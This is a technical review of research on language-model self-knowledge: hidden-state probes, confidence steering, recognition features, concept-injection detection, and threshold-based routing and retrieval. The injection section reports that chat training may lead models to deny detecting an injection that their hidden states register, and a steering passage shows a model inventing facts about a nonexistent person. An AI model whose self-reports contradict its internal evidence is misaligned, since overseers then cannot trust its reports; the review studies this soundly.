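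In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Each question was a logic puzzle with a few facts and rules, and the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in attempts where the model hadn't yet stated an answer.

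Most of the probe's apparent lead depended on leaving puzzle difficulty out of the comparison. In the first test, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for a comparison method that used the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and gave the comparison method six facts about each one, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. On these puzzles the probe had an AUROC of 0.683 and the comparison method 0.681. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

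The probe did better on the test within questions, which compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle. It scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, versus 52% for the comparison method. So the hidden states contained information besides the puzzle's difficulty.

That doesn't show the signal is private to the model, because the visible text also predicts which attempt is right. DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the text of the same 48 tokens, picked the right attempt 72% of the time, and a simple classifier based on word counts did so 75% of the time. The probes' accuracy also depended heavily on which attempt stated its answer first. Kirin compared all 237 pairs, including those from the training questions, using probes that hadn't trained on the question being scored. The probes were right in 76% of the pairs in which the wrong attempt stated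 its answer first, and in 52% of the others. They may mostly have detected that the model was rushing.

The result is also narrow. The probe picked the right attempt in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on a related version of Ouro, both within the range of chance. Kirin's comparison with readers of the visible text is still worth copying, especially since *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one popular benchmark by comparing answer texts alone.

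### Errors that resemble knowledge

Even information specific to a model may reflect something other than whether the model is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject.

They give the example of a model completing the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears with Chicago so often that the association is strong, and the model recalls it much as it would recall a fact. By contrast, a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland simply because Portland is a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago answer an associated error and the Portland answer an unassociated one. (They contrast the Chicago error with a supposedly correct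 answer, that Obama studied in Chicago. That is wrong too. He taught law there but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

To sort real errors into these two groups, they had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 such sentences based on Wikidata. For each wrong completion, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct completions, they counted the error as associated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

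They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct completions, using equal numbers of both. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
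| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

For Llama, detection works well for unassociated errors (AUROC 0.86 to 0.93) and poorly for associated ones (0.48 to 0.69). Part of this contrast comes from the sorting rule, which defines unassociated errors as those that depend little on the subject, so a probe that detects such dependence should find them. Cheang and colleagues also checked the distinction by disturbing the hidden states directly, which doesn't rely on the same attention measurement, and associated errors again behaved like correct answers.

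The last row of the table uses page views, which involve no model, to predict errors. For Llama's unassociated errors, page views come within 0.06 of the best probe. A good score on those errors is therefore evidence of privileged knowledge only if it clearly beats the score from the subject's popularity. On associated errors, popularity is useless, but the probe at the last token still has an AUROC of 0.69. This result is more interesting, though the signal is too weak to rely on.

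Associated errors are also more common for popular subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's completions for subjects in roughly the top third of the popularity scale and 1% for the least popular subjects. If a system's users mostly ask about famous people, it could therefore miss a larger share of its errors than a test on obscure subjects would suggest.

More training doesn't easily solve the problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those with associated errors. Fine-tuning it on associated errors raised the 28% only to 33%.

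They did not test asking the model for its confidence. P(Yes) would probably do badly on associated errors too, since it tends to rank questions about popular misconceptions backwards.

### The missing test for P(Yes)

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from trained readouts. The closest thing to a test of prompted ones is an additional experiment by Xiao, Patil and colleagues, in which five models without any fine-tuning predicted their own and one another's success on the basis of the probability of "yes". These are the AUROCs:

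| Model whose success is predicted | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **0.633** | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | **0.695** | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | **0.717** | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

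Each column is one predictor, and the figures in bold are for models predicting themselves. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model. The bold figures average 0.685 and the others 0.694, so there is no sign that models have an advantage in predicting themselves.

However, the paper doesn't say whether the predictors were given the answers here. The high AUROCs for Qwen3-8B suggest that they were, because even fine-tuned predictors given only the question stayed below 0.79. If so, the grid mainly shows which models are good at checking answers. The researchers also read the "yes" only from the model's output, not from the hidden layers.

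No published study appears to have tested whether one model's P(Yes), read from its hidden layers before it answers, predicts another model's success. The experiment would be simple:

1. Choose at least three models of similar size, and add a close relative of one of them, such as another fine-tuned version of the same base model. Have them all answer the same questions, and grade the answers in the same way.
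2. Give each model the can-you-answer prompt. Record its Internal Confidence, and its P(Yes) at the last token in every layer.
3. Use each model's scores to predict every model's success, and fill in a grid like the one above. Compare the average for models predicting themselves with the average for the rest.
4. For each pair of models, keep the questions that only one of them got right. Replace each model's scores with their ranks among all the questions, so that a general lean towards "Yes" has no effect. Count how often the model that was right ranks the question higher than the other model does. Without privileged knowledge, this should happen about half the time.
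5. Predict a model's success from the other models' scores, the subject's popularity and the question's length. Then add the model's own P(Yes), and see whether the AUROC improves on new questions.

The last step is needed because the grid alone would overstate the case for P(Yes). Unlike a peer probe, a peer's P(Yes) isn't trained on the target model's successes and failures. A model's P(Yes) could therefore beat its peers' in the grid and still add nothing to a trained classifier that sees only the question.

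The experiment would need many questions. If the models agree on 80% of them, 10,000 questions leave 2,000 disagreements per pair, and the count in step 4 has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. That error could easily hide an advantage as small as the one Ashuach and colleagues found. With 50,000 questions the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and TriviaQA is large enough for that.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models in an early version of step 4, but they had trained those models to produce the score. P(Yes) might show a smaller self-advantage than they found, because a model that has never learned to assess itself may base its "Yes" mostly on how familiar the question sounds.

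Reading every layer would also help explain the low decision centers that Chen and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. For Phi-3 and Llama, these centers were in the first third of the network, around or below the depth where the self-probes' advantage began. If P(Yes) follows the same pattern, another model's P(Yes) at a similar depth should predict Llama's success on TruthfulQA about as well as Llama's own P(Yes) does.

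## Testing whether the model itself uses the signal

Even if a probe finds information about a model's success that no other model's hidden states contain, the model might never use it. Later layers ignore some of what a hidden state contains, and a probe can't show which parts affect them.

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the model's behavior changes. They choose a direction d, such as the difference of means, and add a multiple of it to the hidden state h at one layer:

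new h = h + α × d

In steering, researchers add a multiple of the signal's direction, d, to the hidden state h at one layer, then let the remaining layers run as usual. With h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), adding two units of d gives (5, 4). If the model relies on d as a measure of confidence, adding it should produce more answers and fewer refusals, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Researchers can also erase the direction by removing the part of h that lies along d, which gives (0, 4) in the same example. If erasing it changes nothing, the model either didn't use the direction or has the same information elsewhere.

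Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's hidden state disturbs the model, so a fair test includes random vectors of the same size for comparison. The test must also measure an outcome other than the yes/no readout, because adding the "Yes" row of the unembedding matrix minus the "No" row to the last hidden state raises P(Yes) by arithmetic alone, regardless of what the model knows.

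### Steering confidence in Gemma 3 27B

The most direct test of whether a model acts on its confidence is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by researchers at Google DeepMind. They turned SimpleQA's factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In one round, the model had to pick one of the four. In another, it could choose a fifth option, which meant not answering, and the prompt advised it to do so if it saw no clearly correct answer. (Every question did have one.)

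They then steered Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers:

1. From the round with the fifth option, they kept only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the comparison would reflect confidence and not success.
2. For each question, they subtracted the probability of the fifth option from the probability of the best real option.
3. They took 25 questions with large differences and 25 with small ones, balanced so that no answer number dominated either group.
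4. They took the difference of means between the two groups, using the hidden states at the last token of the prompt.
5. They scaled the result to 3% of the hidden state's usual length, multiplied it by 0.5 to 2, and added or subtracted it while Gemma processed 500 new questions.

Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. The table shows the results per 100 questions at the two steering extremes, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The numbers of right and wrong answers are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

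| Steering | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0 | 49.9 | 43.1 |

The effect was largest at layer 31, halfway up the network. Even the strongest push was only 6% of the hidden state's length, so Gemma is sensitive to this direction.

It is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The researchers chose the two groups partly by how probable the fifth option was, so the steering vector may partly represent choosing or avoiding option 5. Their analysis of the mechanism has a similar problem. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the fifth option to the real ones, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, so moving probability away from option 5 is nearly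 the same as declining less often. The 67% figure is therefore weak evidence about what caused the shift.

Confidence from the first round doesn't have this problem, because the fifth option didn't exist yet. It predicted which questions the models would later decline. For GPT-4o, its effect was about ten times that of the question's difficulty or wording. This evidence is correlational, but together with the steering results it is good evidence that models act on something like confidence.

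Acting on confidence is different from detecting one's own errors. In the earlier probe results, Gemma's hidden state just before the answer predicted its stated confidence and answer probability fairly well, but it poorly predicted whether the answer would be right (AUROC 0.59). The answer probability itself predicted correctness only slightly better (0.62). After the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, any remaining information about correctness predicted abstention essentially at chance (AUROC 0.51).

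The table is consistent with this. Steering towards high confidence produced about 60 more answers per 100 questions than steering towards low confidence. If Gemma's other answers stayed the same, about half of the extra answers were right, compared with 59% of the answers it gave under low-confidence steering. So the questions it declined were only somewhat harder for it than the ones it answered.

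Some models hardly act on their confidence without a suitable prompt. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions in the round with the fifth option, so the researchers left that model out. In a later round, they told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find a better one.

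### Features for known and unknown names

A model could also decide whether to answer by checking whether it recognizes the person or thing in the question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for such a check in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. These directions, or features, often correspond to something a person can recognize.

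The researchers tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they searched for features that, across all four kinds of name, were active on one group but not the other. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 in the smaller model.

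Steering with these features changed how often the chat version of the smaller model refused to answer 100 questions about unknown names:

- Adding the "unknown" feature led to refusals on almost all of them.
- Removing that direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state greatly reduced refusals.
- Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. The model normally refused a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with this feature added it invented an answer.

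The researchers also steered with ten random features for comparison. The 9-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The removal is better evidence than the addition that the model normally uses this signal. To add a feature, Ferrando and colleagues used a push about twice as long as the hidden state. Relative to the hidden state, that is more than 30 times the largest push in the Gemma 3 study. Such a large push shows what a direction can do to a model, but it may move the hidden state to a point it never comes close to in ordinary use.

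They also found that the signal works partly through attention heads in later layers that copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt. Adding the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for famous names. The signal therefore affects whether the model retrieves the facts, as well as whether it refuses.

One of their experiments comes close to testing P(Yes). They asked the model, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", varying the name, and measured the "Yes" score minus the "No" score. Adding the "unknown" feature to known names lowered the difference, and adding the "known" feature to unknown names raised it slightly. So a model's yes/no reply about its knowledge depends at least slightly on whether it recognizes the name. But without steering, the model still leaned towards "Yes" for unknown names.

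A model can recognize Barack Obama and still give his birthplace as Chicago, and a recognition signal would make it more likely to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that is more closely related to errors, in the older chat model Gemma 2B. At the end of the prompt, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, excluding refusals. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". But their steering experiments used the recognition features, so they show that the model uses a signal about names, but don't show that it uses the signal that best predicts its mistakes.

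### Planting a concept and reading "yes" at each layer

Other experiments also read "yes" and "no" layer by layer, as Chen and colleagues do, but ask a question whose true answer the researcher controls. They follow a design by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, in which a researcher computes a direction for a concept such as "bread", adds it to the model's hidden states, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. In Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection about 20% of the time.

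In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They added the concept in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question. The model could therefore detect the concept only through what it had stored about the earlier text. They then started its reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word.

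With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a language model could have access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the network:

| Layers | Effect of the injection on "yes" |
|---|---|
| 21–42 | The researchers add the concept, but "yes" doesn't rise |
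| From about 48 | "Yes" begins to rise |
| 58–62 | The effect is largest, and "yes" approaches 100% |
| Last two or three | The effect drops sharply |

The last layers also weakened the signal in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, even when they looked only at trials in which the model denied an injection. In the middle layers, "yes" was much more probable relative to "no" than it was without an injection, and the final layers reversed most of the increase. (The main text describes the ratio as often 10 to 1,000 times higher, and an appendix as a million to a trillion times higher, so only the direction of the effect is clear.)

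*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation based on Gemma 3 27B, in which certain late features promote "No" by default. An injected concept activates earlier features that suppress these late ones, allowing the model to answer "Yes". The original model, before any chat training, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The trained model made no false claims but missed many injections. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false claims from 0% to 7.3%. Training may therefore teach models to deny detecting an injection even when their hidden states contain evidence of one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues think this could be why the signal fades in their model's last layers, but they haven't tested it.

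### Whether the control questions rule out a general push towards "yes"

An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, and in Llama 3.1 8B that is the whole effect. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts at eight layers and five strengths, and counted any rise in the "Yes" score relative to the "No" score as detection. By this measure, the model was 97.3% accurate with the strongest injection at the first layer. But that injection raised the "Yes" score relative to the "No" score by 3.19 points on the detection question and by 3.22 points on questions with an obvious "no" answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of about zero.

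Without an injection, "No" led "Yes" by 3.96 points, so a gain of 3.19 points for "Yes" would still have left "No" ahead. A researcher who looked only at the model's replies to the control questions would have seen mostly "No" and might have concluded that the injection didn't push the model toward "Yes".

The same problem affects some of the controls in *Latent Introspection*. Obvious yes/no questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, which looks reassuring. But a rise from 0.8% to 39.9% corresponds to a push of about 4.4 points in the score. The table shows what the same push would do from other starting points, if "yes" and "no" were the only possible replies:

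| "Yes" before the push | "Yes" after the push |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.08% |
| 0.8% | 39.9% |
| 50% | 98.8% |

A question with a very obvious answer would therefore hardly move even if the push were general, so questions that start near 50% are a much better control. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included six, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and those moved by at most 8 points, which makes a uniform push an unlikely explanation for their result. Random noise of the same size as the concept also had almost no effect.

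The results were more troubling for four questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The answers shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they shifted more than the answer to the detection question did. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in their controls. Without injections, Qwen3-235B wrongly said "yes" to two of their 20 simple questions. With injections, it said "yes" to these two only 54.0% and 51.5% of the time. Injections may shift any answer the model is unsure about, in either direction.

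Lederman and Mahowald also used controls much closer to the detection question, which kept the description of the experiment but asked about something else. With the strongest injection at layer 30, Qwen answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt that it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections at that layer more often, in 53.9% of trials averaged over all strengths. But at many layers, it answered "yes" about as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. So a bias towards "yes" that depends on the style of the prompt explains some of the apparent detection, and at some layers perhaps all of it.

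*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested whether an injection works only by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction. If it did, reversing a vector that raised "yes" would lower it. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the difference between the two concepts, then its reverse. Gemma detected both versions in 23.3% of the pairs, which a single direction can't explain.

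The controls rule out a simple, uniform push in the larger models, but they don't show that the model is monitoring its own states. Singh and colleagues added trials that used the prompt to steer the model towards a concept, without injecting anything into the hidden states. Four open models often called these trials injections too, even when explicitly told to distinguish them. The models may only be detecting that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that reported tampering whenever a hidden state was too long could also detect injections, without representing anything about the model's own thoughts.

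Lederman and Mahowald likewise argue that models detect a disturbance without identifying it. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could often tell from the hidden layers which of nine concepts they had injected, with near-perfect results for "programming" but no success with "cats" and "bread". They accept that this may show only that traces of the concept persist, not that the model recognizes them as an injection.

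### What carries over to judging whether one can answer

Internal Confidence draws almost entirely on the last two layers, where the injection signal faded, which is a reason to check how P(Yes) behaves just below the top of the network. Such fading matters for can-you-answer questions only if the last layers lower P(Yes) more for some questions than for others. If they do, a score from a few layers further down could rank the questions better. The last layers might also distort the two kinds of reply in different ways, because the models answer "No" by default when asked about an injection but tend to answer "Yes" when asked whether they can answer a question.

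Researchers can also reuse the controls from injection experiments. Hahami and colleagues avoided the push towards "yes" by asking which of ten sentences contained the injection. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, but only when the injection was in an early layer. A researcher could similarly show a model two questions and ask which one it is more likely to answer correctly. A general bias towards "yes" couldn't affect the choice, and asking in both orders would cancel a preference for the first or second question.

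The ability to detect injections doesn't carry over to judging whether the model can answer a question. An injection is an artificial, often large disturbance to the hidden states, and the right reply depends only on what the researcher did to them. Whether a model can answer a question depends on whether its answer matches the facts. A wrong answer that the model has learned thoroughly may involve no disturbance at all, so a model that detected every injection could still be certain that Obama was born in Chicago. A model could also have a useful sense of which names it knows without detecting any injections.

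None of these studies steers the signal behind Internal Confidence. A researcher could do so by fitting a direction on hidden states from the can-you-answer prompt, then adding it to the hidden states while the model answers ordinary questions that don't mention its abilities. If refusals changed, and random directions of the same size had no such effect, the model would be using the signal to decide whether to answer. If only the reply to the can-you-answer prompt changed, P(Yes) could still predict right answers, but there would be no evidence that the model relies on the signal for that decision.

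## Using the score to answer, look up or pass the question on

A readout can improve a system's decisions even if the model itself doesn't use the signal. The system usually compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the model answers from memory. Otherwise, the system retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt, calls a larger model, or declines to answer.

### Where to put the threshold

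The best threshold depends on what each outcome costs. Suppose the score p is well calibrated, so the model answers 70% of questions correctly when p is 0.70. Looking a question up costs 10 cents, and the model still gets 20% of those questions wrong. Declining costs 50 cents in lost goodwill. If a wrong answer costs C dollars, the expected costs are:

answer: (1 − p) × C

look up: 0.10 + 0.20 × C

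decline: 0.50

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if p is above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 0.30 | look up (expected cost $0.14) |
| $1 | 0.70 | look up ($0.30) |
| $10 | 0.95 | decline ($0.50) |

The threshold rises with the price of a wrong answer, and above $2 declining is cheaper than looking things up. If the system could not decline, the threshold would be only 0.79 when a wrong answer costs $10. It could never go above 0.80, because the model is right only 80% of the time after a lookup. The same formula applies to passing the question to a larger model, with the price of the call replacing the 10 cents and the larger model's error rate replacing the 20%.

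The example assumes that lookups work equally well for every question, but a search may find little for the questions a model can't answer. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 500 of MuSiQue's multi-fact questions. It got 10.6% right from memory and 10.0% with retrieved passages. Even if the system could read the model's knowledge perfectly and retrieved only for the questions the model would get wrong, it would get at most 20.6% right.

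### The two trials of Internal Confidence

Chen and colleagues tried Internal Confidence in two systems, both on TriviaQA. In the first, Phi-3 3.8B answers from memory if the question's score is above the threshold. Otherwise it receives the web search results that come with the dataset. In the second, Phi answers the questions with high scores and passes the rest to Llama-3.1-8B.

They varied the threshold and plotted accuracy. In both systems they found a range of thresholds that trade accuracy for fewer calls, and an "optimal point" at which the system makes fewer calls without losing accuracy. They don't report how many retrievals or calls this saves.

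They also don't compare using the score with choosing questions at random. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right alone and 70% with documents. Retrieving documents for a random half of the questions would give 60%, so if a score selects half of them, only the accuracy above 60% is due to the score. Phi's AUROC on TriviaQA is 64.7%. If half the questions are answerable, and the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width, looking up the lower-scoring half would catch about 60% of the questions Phi gets wrong, compared with 50% for a random half.

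It can be easy to retrieve less often without losing accuracy, because retrieved documents sometimes lead the model to a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 63.6% of questions correctly with no retrieval and 61.0% when it always received Wikipedia passages. In that setting, deciding at random whether to retrieve would be more accurate on average than always retrieving.

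Averaging over layers and tokens made no difference for Phi, so both trials would probably have gone about as well with a plain P(Yes) from the last cell.

### Scoring a finished answer instead

A system can also let the model answer first and then judge the answer. The simplest such score is sequence probability, the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token it wrote. Perplexity uses the same probabilities but averages them over the answer's length. EigValLaplacian samples several answers and measures how well they agree. Chen and colleagues compared eight such methods with Internal Confidence on Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives AUROCs in percent and seconds per question:

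| Dataset | Internal Confidence | Sequence probability | Best answer-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.8 (0.3 s) | 68.5 (25.1 s) | Sequence probability |
| TriviaQA | 71.9 (0.2 s) | 76.9 (2.5 s) | EigValLaplacian, 78.1 (12.4 s) |
| SciQ | 62.6 (0.2 s) | 70.3 (3.9 s) | Perplexity, 71.5 (12.9 s) |

Chen and colleagues write that Internal Confidence has the best AUROC on GSM8K, but in their table sequence probability scores 1.7 points higher. That gap could be chance, since with 4,000 test questions each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The gaps on TriviaQA and SciQ are too large to be chance. They acknowledge in their limitations section that Internal Confidence lags behind answer-based methods.

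On GSM8K, Internal Confidence is 84 times as fast as sequence probability, but a real system would save much less time because the model still has to write answers to the questions it keeps. Suppose the system passes 40% of the questions on. With sequence probability, the model writes an answer to every question, which takes 25.1 seconds on average. With Internal Confidence, it takes 0.3 seconds to score each question and 25.1 seconds to answer each of the remaining 60%, for an average of 15.4 seconds per question. That saves 39%, and the saving shrinks as the system passes on fewer questions.

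The timings are only rough. Perplexity and sequence probability are both computed from one answer and its token probabilities, yet their reported times on GSM8K are 9.8 and 25.1 seconds.

Scoring the question first therefore makes the most sense when answers are long and the system passes many questions on. For a trivia answer of a few words, waiting for the answer takes little extra time and gives a better score.

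### Why a threshold doesn't carry over to new questions

A threshold that works on one dataset can fail badly on another, even for the same model. These are the results for Internal Confidence on two harder datasets, in percent:

| Model | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | MuSiQue AUROC | MuSiQue ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 61.2 | 18.2 | 65.5 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 67.4 | 64.3 | 74.4 |
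| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.0 | 10.3 | 57.6 | 5.4 |

Llama's score ranks questions about as well on MuSiQue as on GSM8K, where its AUROC is 65.7. But its calibration error is 3.1 on GSM8K and 74.4 on MuSiQue. If the error on MuSiQue is all overconfidence, Llama's average score there is at least 0.74 and its accuracy is at most 26%.

The threshold of 0.70 from the example in which a wrong answer costs $1 would work roughly as intended on GSM8K. On MuSiQue, however, Llama would probably answer most of the questions from memory. Answering all of them from memory would cost at least 74 cents per question, compared with 30 cents for looking them all up, if the lookups worked as well as in the example.

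Calibration also differs across the three models. Qwen's calibration error on MuSiQue is only 5.4, so a developer who replaced Qwen with Llama and kept the threshold would get very different behavior on the same questions.

### Recalibrating on a small labeled set

The remedy is to collect some questions of the kind the system will face, grade the model's answers, and learn how the scores relate to accuracy. A common method is Platt scaling. One version first converts the score to log-odds, x = ln(score / (1 − score)), and then computes

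recalibrated p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × x + b))

The researcher chooses a and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This is logistic regression with a single input, so it needs far fewer labels than training a probe does.

For an overconfident model, the fit might give a = 1 and b = −3.5. A raw score of 0.99 then becomes 0.75, 0.95 becomes 0.36, and 0.80 becomes 0.11. With a threshold of 0.70, the model would answer all three questions using the raw scores, but only the first using the adjusted scores. The AUROC stays the same unless a is negative, which reverses the ranking. This would happen for the last cell on TruthfulQA.

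Recalibration can't fix a score that barely separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Llama's AUROC on SimpleQA is 55.6. If Llama got 10% of the questions right and its scores followed bell curves, nearly all of the recalibrated scores would fall between 7% and 14%. Few sensible thresholds lie in that range, so the system should treat every question the same way.

A developer can also skip the probabilities and pick the threshold that would have cost least on the labeled questions. The six questions from the first section have scores from 0.60 to 0.95. If a wrong answer costs $1 and a lookup costs 30 cents, including the cost of any errors that remain after it, a threshold of 0.70 costs $1.60 in total, for one wrong answer and two lookups. A threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 costs $1.20, for four lookups and no wrong answers. The higher threshold costs less because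 these scores are overconfident.

Six questions are far too few in practice. Even with 100 questions, if 50 score above the cut-off and the model gets 70% of those right, that accuracy has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, measured how much accuracy is lost when the settings of a system that chooses among several models are fixed in advance. For each accuracy target, they picked the cheapest setting that reached it on calibration questions and applied that setting to test questions from the same dataset. The system missed its targets by 2.2 to 5.3 points. Chen and colleagues appear to have picked their optimal points from the accuracy curves themselves, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

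### Predicting whether retrieval will help

Internal Confidence estimates whether the model can answer alone, but a retrieval decision depends on how much the documents would improve the answer. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained a readout to predict that improvement. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on the question alone, and again on the question with five retrieved passages.
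2. Take the final hidden state from each run and convert it into a predicted answer quality with a linear layer.
3. Compare the two predictions, and use the passages only if they should improve the answer.

They also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how the model processes each prompt. As with P(IK), the results therefore reflect what the model can learn to predict as well as what its hidden states already contained. Training used 24,000 questions from each dataset.

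Dado and colleagues tested Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, with three measures of answer quality. With passages from a keyword search, the readout's choices closed an average of 32% of the gap between always using the passages and choosing perfectly for every question. With a better, embedding-based search, they closed 12%, and in five of 18 comparisons they did no better than always using the passages. A readout can improve answers less when retrieved passages rarely make them worse.

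The gains are small in absolute terms. With GPT-4o as the judge, Falcon's average quality with the keyword search rose from 0.764 to 0.78 on TriviaQA and from 0.477 to 0.50 on Natural Questions. It hardly changed on HotpotQA.

The readout produces 82% to 95% fewer tokens than the best predictor in the study, which compares two finished answers. But it doesn't save searches, because it needs the retrieved passages. Statistics available before the search, such as how rare the question's words are, had almost no correlation with the benefit of retrieval. Letting the model write the first few tokens of both answers improved the predictions considerably, and the improvement leveled off at about eight tokens.

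After a search, a system can also check whether the documents contain an answer. The classifier that Huq and colleagues trained on one hidden layer does this. For Qwen3-4B, it wrongly approved 8% of the cases in which the documents had no answer or contradicted each other. When the researchers instead told the model to refuse or point out the conflict, it wrongly answered an average of 28% of these cases across four prompts. Two classifiers given only the text had accuracies of 0.36 and 0.37, barely above the 0.33 expected from guessing.

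The classifier doesn't always beat prompting. For gpt-oss-20b, the best prompt matched the classifier's accuracy of 0.82. The classifier also got worse as the number of documents grew, especially when it had trained on shorter prompts.

### Choosing among several models

With more than two models, a single threshold is no longer enough. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained a probe for each of five options: two models with 7 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For each problem, their system picks the option with the highest value of

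predicted success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much the cost matters. On MATH, the system matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort for 70% less money. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, it matched the best option's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75, about a third less.

On GSM8K, it chose a 7-billion-parameter maths model, which scored 94.5% for $0.34, while gpt-oss-20b at high effort scored 94.4% for $2.40. The models' averages are enough to make that choice without a score for each question.

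The probes were least reliable for the option that uses the most compute. As gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Using a small neural network instead raised it to 0.76.

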